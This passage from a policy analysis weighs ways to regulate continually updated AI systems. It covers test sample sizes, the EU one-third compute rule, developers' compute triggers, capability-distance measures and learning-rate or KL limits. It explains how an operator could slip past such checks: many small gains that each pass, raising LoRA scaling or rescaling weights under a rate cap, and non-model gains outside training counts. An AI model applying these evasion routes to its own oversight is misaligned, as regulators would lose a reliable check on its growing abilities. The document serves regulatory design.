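Supporters of testing can point out that these problems are worst at the frontier. Testers can still easily write tasks that a customer-service agent fails, and its results are less likely to exceed what the test can measure. Testers can also combine tests with other evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers incidents inside the developer's company and whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. A count of gradient steps is no better at revealing hidden ability, since it doesn't measure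 ability.

### Noise, and small gains that add up

Even a well-designed test gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose the agent solves 50 per cent of security problems before an update and 52 per cent after it. To detect that difference reliably, each version has to attempt

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent problems, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The number 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). The answer is about 9,800 problems per version. A one-point gain would take about 39,000. With only 100 problems per version, the test could reliably detect nothing smaller than a gain of about 20 points.

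Testers need far fewer problems if they give both versions the same ones. Most problems are easy for both versions or too hard for both, and only those on which the versions differ affect the comparison. If the new version alone solves 6 per cent of the problems and the old version alone solves 4 per cent, the gain is still two points, but detecting it takes about 2,000 problems, a fifth as many as when each version gets different problems.

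The effect of noise also depends on what happens when a test is inconclusive. A small test favours the operator if an update passes unless testers detect a gain, but it delays the update if testers must first rule out a gain larger than two points. Under the stricter rule, testers would need about 7,700 independent problems, or about 1,550 shared ones with the same amount of disagreement, for an update that changed nothing to pass four times out of five. Lonkar's rule also keeps the current version in place when the result is inconclusive.

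Neither approach stops an operator from making many small gains. Suppose each of the agent's Sunday updates adds 0.2 points. With 9,800 independent problems per version, testers would report a gain less than one time in twenty, only slightly more often than for an update that did nothing. Each gain would also be far below a two-point limit. Yet after a year, the agent would solve about 60 per cent of the problems instead of 50.

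The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with last week's model. About 400 independent problems per version are enough to detect a ten-point gain. Lonkar uses a fixed reference to stop protected abilities from slowly eroding, and requires a separate "bridge" test whenever the operator replaces the reference. If testers allow a two-point loss against the current reference and two more at each replacement, the losses could total 12 points after five replacements. Limiting the gain allowed at each step would cap the total gain in the same way.

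Device regulators have similar safeguards. IMDRF wants manufacturers to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes. In the United States, a company can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change control plan, FDA requires the new device to be compared with the version it authorised, before any changes were made under the plan, so that a series of updates doesn't become the new standard.

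A fixed reference is useful only while the test stays the same, but testers eventually have to replace problems that have become too easy. They can restore the comparison by running the old model on the new problems if the operator has kept the old weights, tools and memory. The weights for the travel company's agent take up only 18 gigabytes.

### The cost of testing daily and quarterly

The table compares a system that changes every quarter with one that changes every day. The first three rows below the number of updates are for a single ability and a two-point gain. The last row uses the sample sizes that Lonkar calculates for three abilities and a different target, an effect ten points beyond the required margin.

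| | Quarterly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to test in a year | 4 | 365 |
| Attempts by the new versions, independent problems | 39,000 | 3.6 million |
| Attempts by both versions, shared problems | 16,000 | 1.4 million |
| False reports of a gain, if no update has any effect | one in ten years | nine a year |
| Test observations under Lonkar's rule | 1.3 million | 265 million |

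If each attempt costs a dollar, testing one ability with shared problems costs about $16,000 a year for the quarterly system and $1.4 million for the daily one. The number of observations Lonkar calculates grows faster than the number of updates, because the rule limits the chance of ever accepting a bad update to 5 per cent over an unlimited series, so each test has to be stricter than the last. The first update needs 84,564 observations per ability and the hundredth needs 231,929. Over a year, the daily system needs about 200 times as many observations as the quarterly one, although it changes only 91 times as often. Lonkar acknowledges that the method is deliberately conservative and that other methods may need less data.

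Supporters of testing can cite Cursor's evaluations before each release as a practical precedent. But those evaluations check whether models have become worse at their normal work, and new material for that kind of test is easy to get. The travel company, for example, gets 5,000 new tickets a week. Its customers don't send it new security problems, so someone has to write them, check the answers and look for cheating. New problems therefore take the most work to produce for the abilities that matter most to a safety rule.

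Operators could save money by testing some changes less. Lonkar suggests sorting updates by risk in advance, so that a wording change gets a lighter review than one that gives the agent access to sensitive data. A company that updates its system daily could also run a short test each day and a full comparison with a fixed reference each quarter. The full comparison would catch gains that had built up slowly, but customers might already have been using the more capable system for three months.

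## The case for using input limits to decide when to test

Input limits are easy to apply but misjudge many updates. Testing the outcome is more accurate, but repeating the tests after every change takes a lot of work. Some regulators and developers therefore use an input threshold to decide when to test. On this view, the threshold is too crude to justify forbidding an update but good enough to show when a new evaluation is due.

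The main advantage is that a false alarm does much less harm. A ban would stop the travel company from releasing the agent it had retrained on 500,000 tickets in the new house style. With a trigger, the company could release the agent after paying for a test that found no gain in ability. If each attempt at a test problem costs a dollar, as in the earlier example, comparing two versions on one ability costs about $4,000. A regulator can therefore set the cap c far lower than a ban would allow, and catch more of the updates that do add ability.

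Using a trigger also costs the operator less than testing everything. Testing one ability after every update costs the daily system about $1.4 million a year. A trigger that picked out one update in twenty would reduce that to about $70,000, but nobody would test the other nineteen updates. A false pass is as serious under a trigger as under a ban, so a trigger still needs a reasonably tight relation between the input q and the gain Δ.

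### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

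Many developers don't publish their training compute, so the Commission also set fallback values:

| What the modifier can find out | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | one third of that compute |
| No estimate possible, and the original model has systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| No estimate possible, and the original is any other general-purpose model | about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

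The fallback values are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP and a third of 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission normally treats a model that generates language or images as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP.

A modification that crosses the threshold is still legal, but the new provider has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the data it used, and document what it changed, including its tests and their results. The provider has to carry out a full safety evaluation of the modified model only if the original model has systemic risk. In that case it must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks.

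The European Commission chose a share of the original training compute instead of a fixed amount because training a large model on a given set of data takes more compute than training a small one. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure at present, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It expects that a model modified with a third of the original compute will have changed significantly, but cites no experiment to support that figure.

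The travel company shows how high the threshold is. Training its K2-Horizon model took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, so the company would become a provider after using more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A Sunday update uses at most 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even if the updates add up, it would take

3 × 10²³ / 6 × 10¹⁷ = 500,000 updates

or nearly 10,000 years of Sundays. If the K2 Team had published nothing, the fallback value would apply, and the company would reach it after about 55,000 updates, or a little over 1,000 years. The researchers Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos have proposed a threshold of 15 per cent, but that would still take the company more than 4,000 years.

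The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. Its online FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications currently use so much compute. A high threshold makes sense for deciding who should keep a model's paperwork up to date, but a regulator deciding when to test for new abilities would need a much lower one.

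The count is also less exact than it appears. Providers' compute estimates may be off by 30 per cent in either direction. If a company reports that its modification used 30 per cent of the original compute, the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 56 per cent, because both estimates behind that figure may be off by that much. For models with systemic risk, the count includes compute spent on generating private training data, even if the developer discards some of the data. It excludes compute spent on training a stronger model whose answers the modified model learns to imitate, although this can give the modified model new abilities.

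### Updates that add up, and updates by the original provider

Suppose a company runs a loop like Cursor's on another developer's model that is as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the figures used earlier, each five-hour cycle takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, one six-thousandth of the compute used for the original training. The company never comes close to the threshold if each cycle counts as a separate modification, but if the cycles are added together, it crosses the threshold after 2,000 of them, or about 14 months.

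The guidelines don't settle which reading is right. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick points out this omission and advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and counts training compute cumulatively elsewhere. Under the consultation draft, a modifier could have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it knew that the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines' section on modifiers has no such clause.

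The one-third rule does not apply to an original provider that keeps updating its own model. The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life, because developers merge, compress and retrain models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Under the guidelines, the K2 Team could train its model on another 20 trillion tokens and still have the same model, while an outside company that did half as much training would become the provider of a modified model.

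The original provider must still keep its documentation current, track its total compute, and notify the Commission if that total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. But no set amount of further training requires it to run a particular test. That suits the one-third rule's purpose, which is to divide responsibility between companies in a supply chain, but it makes the rule a poor model for a law on self-improvement, where the central case is a developer whose system keeps learning under the developer's own control.

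Orrick notes that the guidelines also don't specify who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies with the Act, and thinks the duty probably stays with the original provider. That provider may not know about the change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report it, so Orrick recommends writing a reporting duty into the licence.

### Triggers in California and in developers' own policies

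SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a similar clause. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's safety duties.

For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, this threshold is 30 per cent of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the Californian threshold would have been 3 per cent, while the Commission's would still be a third. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter, as a share of the original compute, for the models that are likely to be most capable.

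AI developers have used triggers to schedule their own tests. Their early safety policies counted "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. If a new technique achieves the same result with a third of the compute, each operation counts three times. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy each set a different multiple:

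| Policy and version | Growth in effective compute that called for new tests | Calendar trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than twofold | none |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | sixfold | every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | fourfold | six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation |

All three companies have since revised these policies, so the figures show how developers set such triggers at the time and may not match their current commitments.

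MIRI's thresholds become less useful as algorithms improve. Effective compute addresses this by counting algorithmic improvements, but someone has to estimate how much each new method adds, usually by comparing the performance of models trained with and without it. So an inspector can no longer check the figure from a training log alone.

Calendar triggers would matter far more than compute triggers for routine updates. The travel company would need about 1.5 million updates to double its model's training compute through Sunday training alone. A three-month deadline would require four tests a year regardless of the number of updates, and those tests would also catch gains from better prompts and tools. This resembles the quarterly comparison with a fixed reference described earlier, with a compute trigger added for unusually large updates.

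### Measuring how far a modified model has moved

To set a better-supported threshold than one third, a regulator needs a way to measure how much a modification changes a model. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to work on this. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two direct measures of change and several proxies. They leave the choice of a numerical threshold to policymakers.

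Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Testers rate the original and the modified model on several broad abilities, then add up the differences without regard to sign. Mathematicians call the result the L1 distance:

d = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + … + |newₙ − oldₙ|

Suppose testers rate the travel company's model on four abilities before and after two updates:

| | Reading | Reasoning | Planning | Knowledge |
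|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| After the first update | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| After the second update | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The first update moves the model by an L1 distance of 0.5 and the second by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The distance from the original to the final version is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, the sum of the two steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the L1 distance largely because it adds up this way, which makes it useful for tracking a series of small changes. With a limit of 1.0, each update would pass by itself but the two together would not. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider the largest change in any single ability, which doesn't add up in the same way. It is 0.5 for the first update and 0.4 for the second, but 0.8, not 0.9, for both together.

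The property holds only while each ability keeps moving in the same direction. If the second update had reversed the gain in reasoning, the sum of the steps would exceed the distance from the original. Losses also add to the L1 distance, just as gains do, so a rule about capability gains would have to count only the increases.

A more serious difficulty for a safety rule is that capability profiles register broad changes and can miss narrow ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a model which improves at only a few specific tasks would not count as new, and they think this is appropriate for general-purpose models. But if an agent learned to find security holes and nothing else, its profile might barely change.

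The second measure compares the two models' answers to individual questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues use Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), a statistic that Goel and colleagues developed to compare language models:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Suppose each version of the agent's model answers 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and the two give the same answer to 85 per cent of the questions. Unrelated models would both be right 64 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The full version of CAPA also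 uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

In this example the score hasn't changed, yet the models disagree on 15 per cent of the questions. Agreement can also stay high while ability rises sharply, if a new version repeats the old one's answers on every easy question and solves many more of the hardest ones. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety for a rule about growing ability. The advantage of CAPA is that testers can choose questions from one field, such as computer security, and look for changes there.

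### Calibrating a cheaper proxy

Both measures require extensive testing, which a trigger is supposed to reduce. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore list quantities that a developer could record during a modification instead:

| Modification | Money and compute | Amount and variety of data | Other measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | size of the update, number of parameters changed |
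| Distillation (imitating another model) | yes | yes | the same, plus features of the model it imitates |
| Unlearning (removing information) | yes | yes | strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning (removing parts of the model) | yes | depends on the method | strength of the pruning |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | no | no | strength of the quantisation |

A regulator could use each quantity as an absolute number or relative to the original model, as the Commission does with compute. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the same number can mean different things under different methods. For example, LoRA takes less compute than adjusting every weight, so the same amount of compute achieves more. The direction of the change matters too, because removing a skill is much easier than adding one. A small update could thoroughly damage a model, so a trigger designed to catch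 every large change in behaviour would have to be low enough to catch that update.

They conclude that only experiments can establish how well these quantities predict change, and set out a protocol for each type of modification:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification, such as compute and the number of parameters changed.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
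3. Apply the modifications to a set of models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profiles before and after.
5. If one quantity, or a combination, predicts the distance well enough, convert the chosen limit on distance into a limit on that quantity.

For the travel company's model, researchers might train hundreds of LoRA add-ons on between 1,000 and 10 million tickets. If nearly all the updates that moved the profile by more than 1.0 had used over a billion tokens, the regulator could require a test for any update that uses more than a set number of tokens, somewhat below a billion. If some updates moved the profile that far with 5 million tokens and others hardly moved it with 5 billion, the fifth step would fail and the regulator would need another proxy.

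Nobody appears to have published results from this protocol. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate it with quantisation of small, older models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Quantisation usually makes a model worse, so even completing that experiment would teach us little about capability gains. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that regulators start with the most popular methods, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA, which are the ones that matter for deployed systems.

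Pacchiardi and colleagues are much less hopeful about proving in advance that a certain amount of fine-tuning cannot change a model's behaviour by more than a certain amount. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon, because the effect of training depends on data that the developer hasn't seen yet. This doubt is compatible with their protocol, which only looks for a quantity that predicts change in most cases. The lack of a guarantee weakens the case for a cap that exempts small updates from testing forever. It matters less for a trigger combined with regular tests, since the next scheduled test may catch a change that the trigger missed.

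### Changes that a provider plans in advance

European law will soon make this a practical question for some systems that learn while in use. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to be reassessed after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial when the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The duties apply from December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). They probably wouldn't cover the travel company's customer-service agent.

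A provider could describe future learning by its inputs, for example "weekly retraining on up to 20,000 applications at a fixed learning rate". But this can't establish that the updated system will stay within the limits of the first assessment if nobody can bound the effect of fine-tuning by its amount. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore find it hard to see how a provider could ensure compliance before the changes happen. A provider could instead set limits on results, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups of applicants, and test each version against them.

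*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), works through several hard cases. It is part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer retrains its recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In another, the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews, but it would not set off a compute trigger because no training takes place.

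Another case shows that a planned update can be harmless in its own system and still cause problems elsewhere. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' surgical risk and a second to monitor them after surgery, with alarm thresholds based on the first program's risk scores. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the monitoring program.

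CERRE wants regulators to publish criteria for recognising substantial modifications and, where feasible, to back them with technical proxies or numerical thresholds. Its example is a threshold on performance, not compute. It also points out that, in the first assessment, providers can choose how broadly to define the changes they foresee. A provider with a broad enough plan might rarely need another assessment, so how well Article 43(4) works as a safeguard will depend on how closely assessors examine these plans.

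### Gains outside the model

All the compute triggers described above count training compute, but most changes to a deployed system between releases involve no training. Goemans and colleagues make this objection to model-based rules in general. They call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains" and describe three kinds that already matter.

Inference gains come from using more compute while a model answers. With one method of combining many attempts at a problem, for example, a 4-billion-parameter model performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gains come from tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gains come from resources that the model's developer doesn't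 have, such as a government's classified list of software vulnerabilities.

A training count misses nearly all of these gains. It would record narrow fine-tuning, but usually as far less than a third of the original compute. The gains also cost little compared with training a new model, and once someone publishes a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. The developer's pre-release tests may therefore understate what users can do with the model a few months later, even if nobody has changed its weights.

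Goemans and colleagues propose rules for systems and companies as well as models. A company that builds a coding assistant much more capable than its base model could run its own safety evaluations, as model developers do. Developers could adopt internal policies that require extra review before they allow a model to reason for longer, or a fresh evaluation when a new scaffold gives a model unexpected abilities. They could also watch public leaderboards and research papers and retest their deployed models when someone finds a better way to use them, so that a discovery triggers the test instead of a quantity of training.

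One reply is that the base model still limits what tools and extra computing time can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that testing the model remains the most effective check. Critics can also argue that the alternatives are costly and untried. Regulators would struggle to find the few systems that matter among a huge number of ordinary ones, and rules for companies can become a formality. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. They want to supplement model tests, not replace them, and agree that most products built on frontier models don't extend what AI can do. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can use them to reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the most advanced systems still depend on the best models.

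The reply is strongest when the original tests were thorough. If the K2 Team had tested its model with a tool for running code, the team might know how well the model finds security holes, and the travel company could rely on that result when it connected such a tool. But the K2 Team couldn't have tested the model with the company's own booking site, customer notes and refund scripts. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would at least record the new tool, and a regulator could then require a test as well as a disclosure.

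Memory is harder to cover with a testing trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count saved memories as a change to the model, because the memories alter only the text it receives. The travel company's agent writes notes all week, so a trigger on every new note would require constant testing. A trigger based on the total size of the store would be practical, but it would react to a thousand harmless customer preferences and miss one short, powerful script.

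## What a cap on the learning rate restricts

Caps and triggers both need a quantity that predicts gains in ability. The learning rate limits only how far each gradient step moves the weights, and even that depends on other settings in the same settings file. Of the seven candidates, it has the name that most suggests a speed limit. A regulator could forbid deployed systems from training at a rate above 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate the travel company uses on Sundays, and an inspector could read the number from the file.

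### One step and many steps

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts η · g from the weights, so

distance moved in one step = η × ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. A cap on η alone doesn't bound this distance, because a steep gradient makes a long step. Training software often "clips" the gradient, shortening it whenever its length exceeds some limit G. Each step is then at most ηG long, and T steps move the weights by at most TηG.

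Engineers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w_new = w_old − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays steady, m̂ and √v̂ are about the same size and the weight moves by about η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. A weight therefore rarely moves further than η in one step, though one whose gradient was zero at every earlier step can move about 3.2η.

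So under Adam a rate cap does have a clear meaning for a single step. Over T steps, each weight can move by roughly Tη. For the travel company's Sunday update, that is

235 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.0047

Suppose a regulator now halves the permitted rate. The company can halve its batches from 64 tickets to 32, so that the same three passes over the data take 470 steps:

470 × (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.0047

The data and the compute are unchanged, and so is the bound on total movement, which is about 0.24 over 52 Sundays at either rate.

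The two runs won't produce identical models. Weights approach the bound only if nearly every step pushes them the same way. If each step were full length but in a random direction, the typical distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.00031 in the first run and 0.00022 in the second. A lower rate with more steps therefore reduces random movement but allows just as much movement in a consistent direction.

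Experiments partly support this. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions. Below the learning rate at which training began to do serious damage, smaller batches generally matched or improved the gain, which the researchers attribute to the extra steps. However, adding a third pass at a lower rate didn't fully recover the gain from two passes at a higher rate. This is a weak test of whether extra steps can make up for a lower rate, since a third pass adds only 50% more steps.

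A regulator could close this gap by capping the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is 0.0047 a week for the travel company. The sum would still have all the other weaknesses of the learning rate.

### The same rate in different systems

Several other settings change the effect of a given rate:

| Change, with the learning rate held fixed | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
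| Halve the batch and use the same data | twice as many steps | twice as many steps |
| Multiply the loss by 10 | steps 10 times as long | no difference |
| Add momentum of 0.9, with a steady gradient | steps up to 10 times as long | no difference |
| Multiply LoRA's scaling factor by 10 | early changes about 100 times as large | about 10 times as large |
| Divide the weights before a normalisation layer by 10 | effective rate 100 times as high | effective rate 10 times as high |

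The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. Multiplying it by 10 doesn't change which model is best, but it multiplies every gradient by 10. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. If that fraction is 0.9 and the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times their original length. Neither effect enlarges Adam's steps, because Adam divides by the gradient's typical size and averages past gradients instead of adding them up.

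LoRA leaves a larger opening. It trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to the frozen weights:

W_new = W + (α / r) · BA

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin the matrices are, and α is the scaling factor. A rate cap limits how fast A and B change, but the engineer can still choose any α. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) compared raising the rate with raising α on a small Llama model, starting from a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an α of 16. Raising α reduced the error on held-out examples further than raising the rate could. In all four of the paper's settings, the best α at ordinary full fine-tuning rates was 256 or more. So an operator under a cap of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could have trained a better-fitting model by raising α than by breaking the cap.

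A cap on the learning rate η alone restricts little, whether or not η and the scaling factor α are interchangeable. Researchers disagree about whether they are. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that tuning one is equivalent to tuning the other, while *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* argues that a high η also amplifies an unhelpful part of each update, which stays relatively small with a high α.

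The effect of a given learning rate also depends on the rank. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that dividing by r shrinks the effective update as the rank grows. Its LoRA experiments on rank used a rate of 10⁻³, 50 times the travel company's. If engineers instead hold the whole multiplier constant, the best rate falls as the rank rises, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). For the same reason, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried seven rates between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each size of update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

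### Normalisation and the size of the weights

A normalisation layer rescales the values passing through it to a standard size. If it follows a layer of weights, multiplying all those weights by a number c leaves the output the same. But the change does affect training, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, shows. Write the weights as c · w′, where w′ is the same set of weights scaled to a length of 1. The gradient for the larger weights is only 1/c times the gradient g′ for w′, so a step of plain gradient descent is

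c · w′_new = c · w′ − (η / c) · g′

Dividing by c gives

w′_new = w′ − (η / c²) · g′

The effective learning rate is therefore η/c². Under Adam it is η/c, because Adam largely ignores the gradient's size, but a step of fixed length still changes larger weights proportionally less. Dividing these weights by 10 before training would leave the model's outputs unchanged and make the effective rate much higher, while the operator's settings file still showed the permitted learning rate.

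Effective rates also drift unintentionally. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured the first layer of an image classifier trained without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The weights grew, and the effective rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data.

Li and Arora (2019) proved in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that training at a constant learning rate with weight decay is exactly equivalent to training without weight decay at a rate that grows exponentially. For one image classifier, a constant rate of 0.1 was equivalent to a rate that grew by 48 per cent with every pass through the training data, or about fiftyfold in ten passes. In the second run, the weights grew too. A cap of 0.1 would permit only the constant-rate run, even though the two networks computed the same function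 throughout.

The proof covers gradient descent with momentum on networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights. Language models also contain normalisation layers, but the scale of many of their weights affects their outputs, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly for them.

The same fine-tuning settings can affect different starting models differently. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned snapshots of the same models from different points in their original training. Later snapshots were "sharper", meaning that small changes to their weights altered their predictions more, and a fixed high learning rate damaged them more. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage jumped for snapshots from the last phase of original training, when its developers lowered the learning rate. The evidence for the link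 is partly correlational, but it suggests that a regulator who calibrated a cap on one version of a model would have to check it again on the next.

### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

Even if a regulator solved all these problems and measured exactly how far the weights moved, that distance would be a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. Moving the weights in some directions affects behaviour far more than moving them the same distance in others. Take a model with two weights and an output of 100 · w₁ + 0.01 · w₂. Moving w₂ by 1 changes the output by 0.01, while moving w₁ by 0.01, a hundredth of the distance, changes it by 1, a hundred times as much.

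In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and tested how much it had forgotten about clothing. Some large weight changes did no harm and some small ones did, so the sum of the absolute changes explained only 34 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Weighting the changes by each weight's estimated importance raised this to 58 per cent.

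Joshi and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in how far a language model's weights moved between runs that caused severe forgetting and runs that didn't. They tracked the movement in three ways, both absolutely and relative to the weights' original size. Both studies concern lost abilities, but a measure that misses the collapse of many old abilities is unlikely to detect one new ability reliably.

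Even the number of weights that change depends on how the software stores them. In some experiments, reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the same training reached the same performance, and the changes were no longer limited to a few weights. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a single step of 0.00002 leaves the weight unchanged unless the software keeps a more precise copy.

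### Limiting the change in outputs

A better repair is to limit how far the model's outputs move. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose the travel company's agent approves a certain kind of refund request 90 per cent of the time and refuses it 10 per cent of the time. After an update, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. Then

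KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

If the update had moved approvals only from 90 to 88 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.002, and with no change it would be zero. The order of the models matters, since putting the new model first in the original example gives 0.31. For a language model, software computes the divergence over possible next tokens and averages it over many prompts.

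Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning limit how much each training step can change a model's outputs. Trust region policy optimisation (2015) looks for the step that most increases expected reward while keeping the average divergence between the old and new outputs below a limit, δ. If a proposed step exceeds the limit, the software shortens it and tries again. Kingma and Ba also describe Adam's learning rate as setting a trust region, but theirs is around the current weights, not the outputs. A limit on output changes still restricts the same thing when an engineer changes the momentum, the LoRA scaling factor or the size of the weights.

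A limit on each step still allows large changes over time, because KL divergence from the original model can grow faster than the number of steps. Raising the probability of an answer from 50 to 52 per cent gives a divergence of 0.0008. Ten such increases take it to 70 per cent, where the divergence from the original is 0.087, more than a hundred times that of the first step. The limit therefore needs a fixed reference, as repeated capability tests do.

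KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than movement in the weights did. In the experiment with digits and clothing, it explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 71 per cent in language models with 3 billion parameters trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They measured it using only prompts from the new task, so a developer can monitor it during training without testing every old ability.

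Other evidence is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation. In some comparisons, the model with the larger divergence had not forgotten more.

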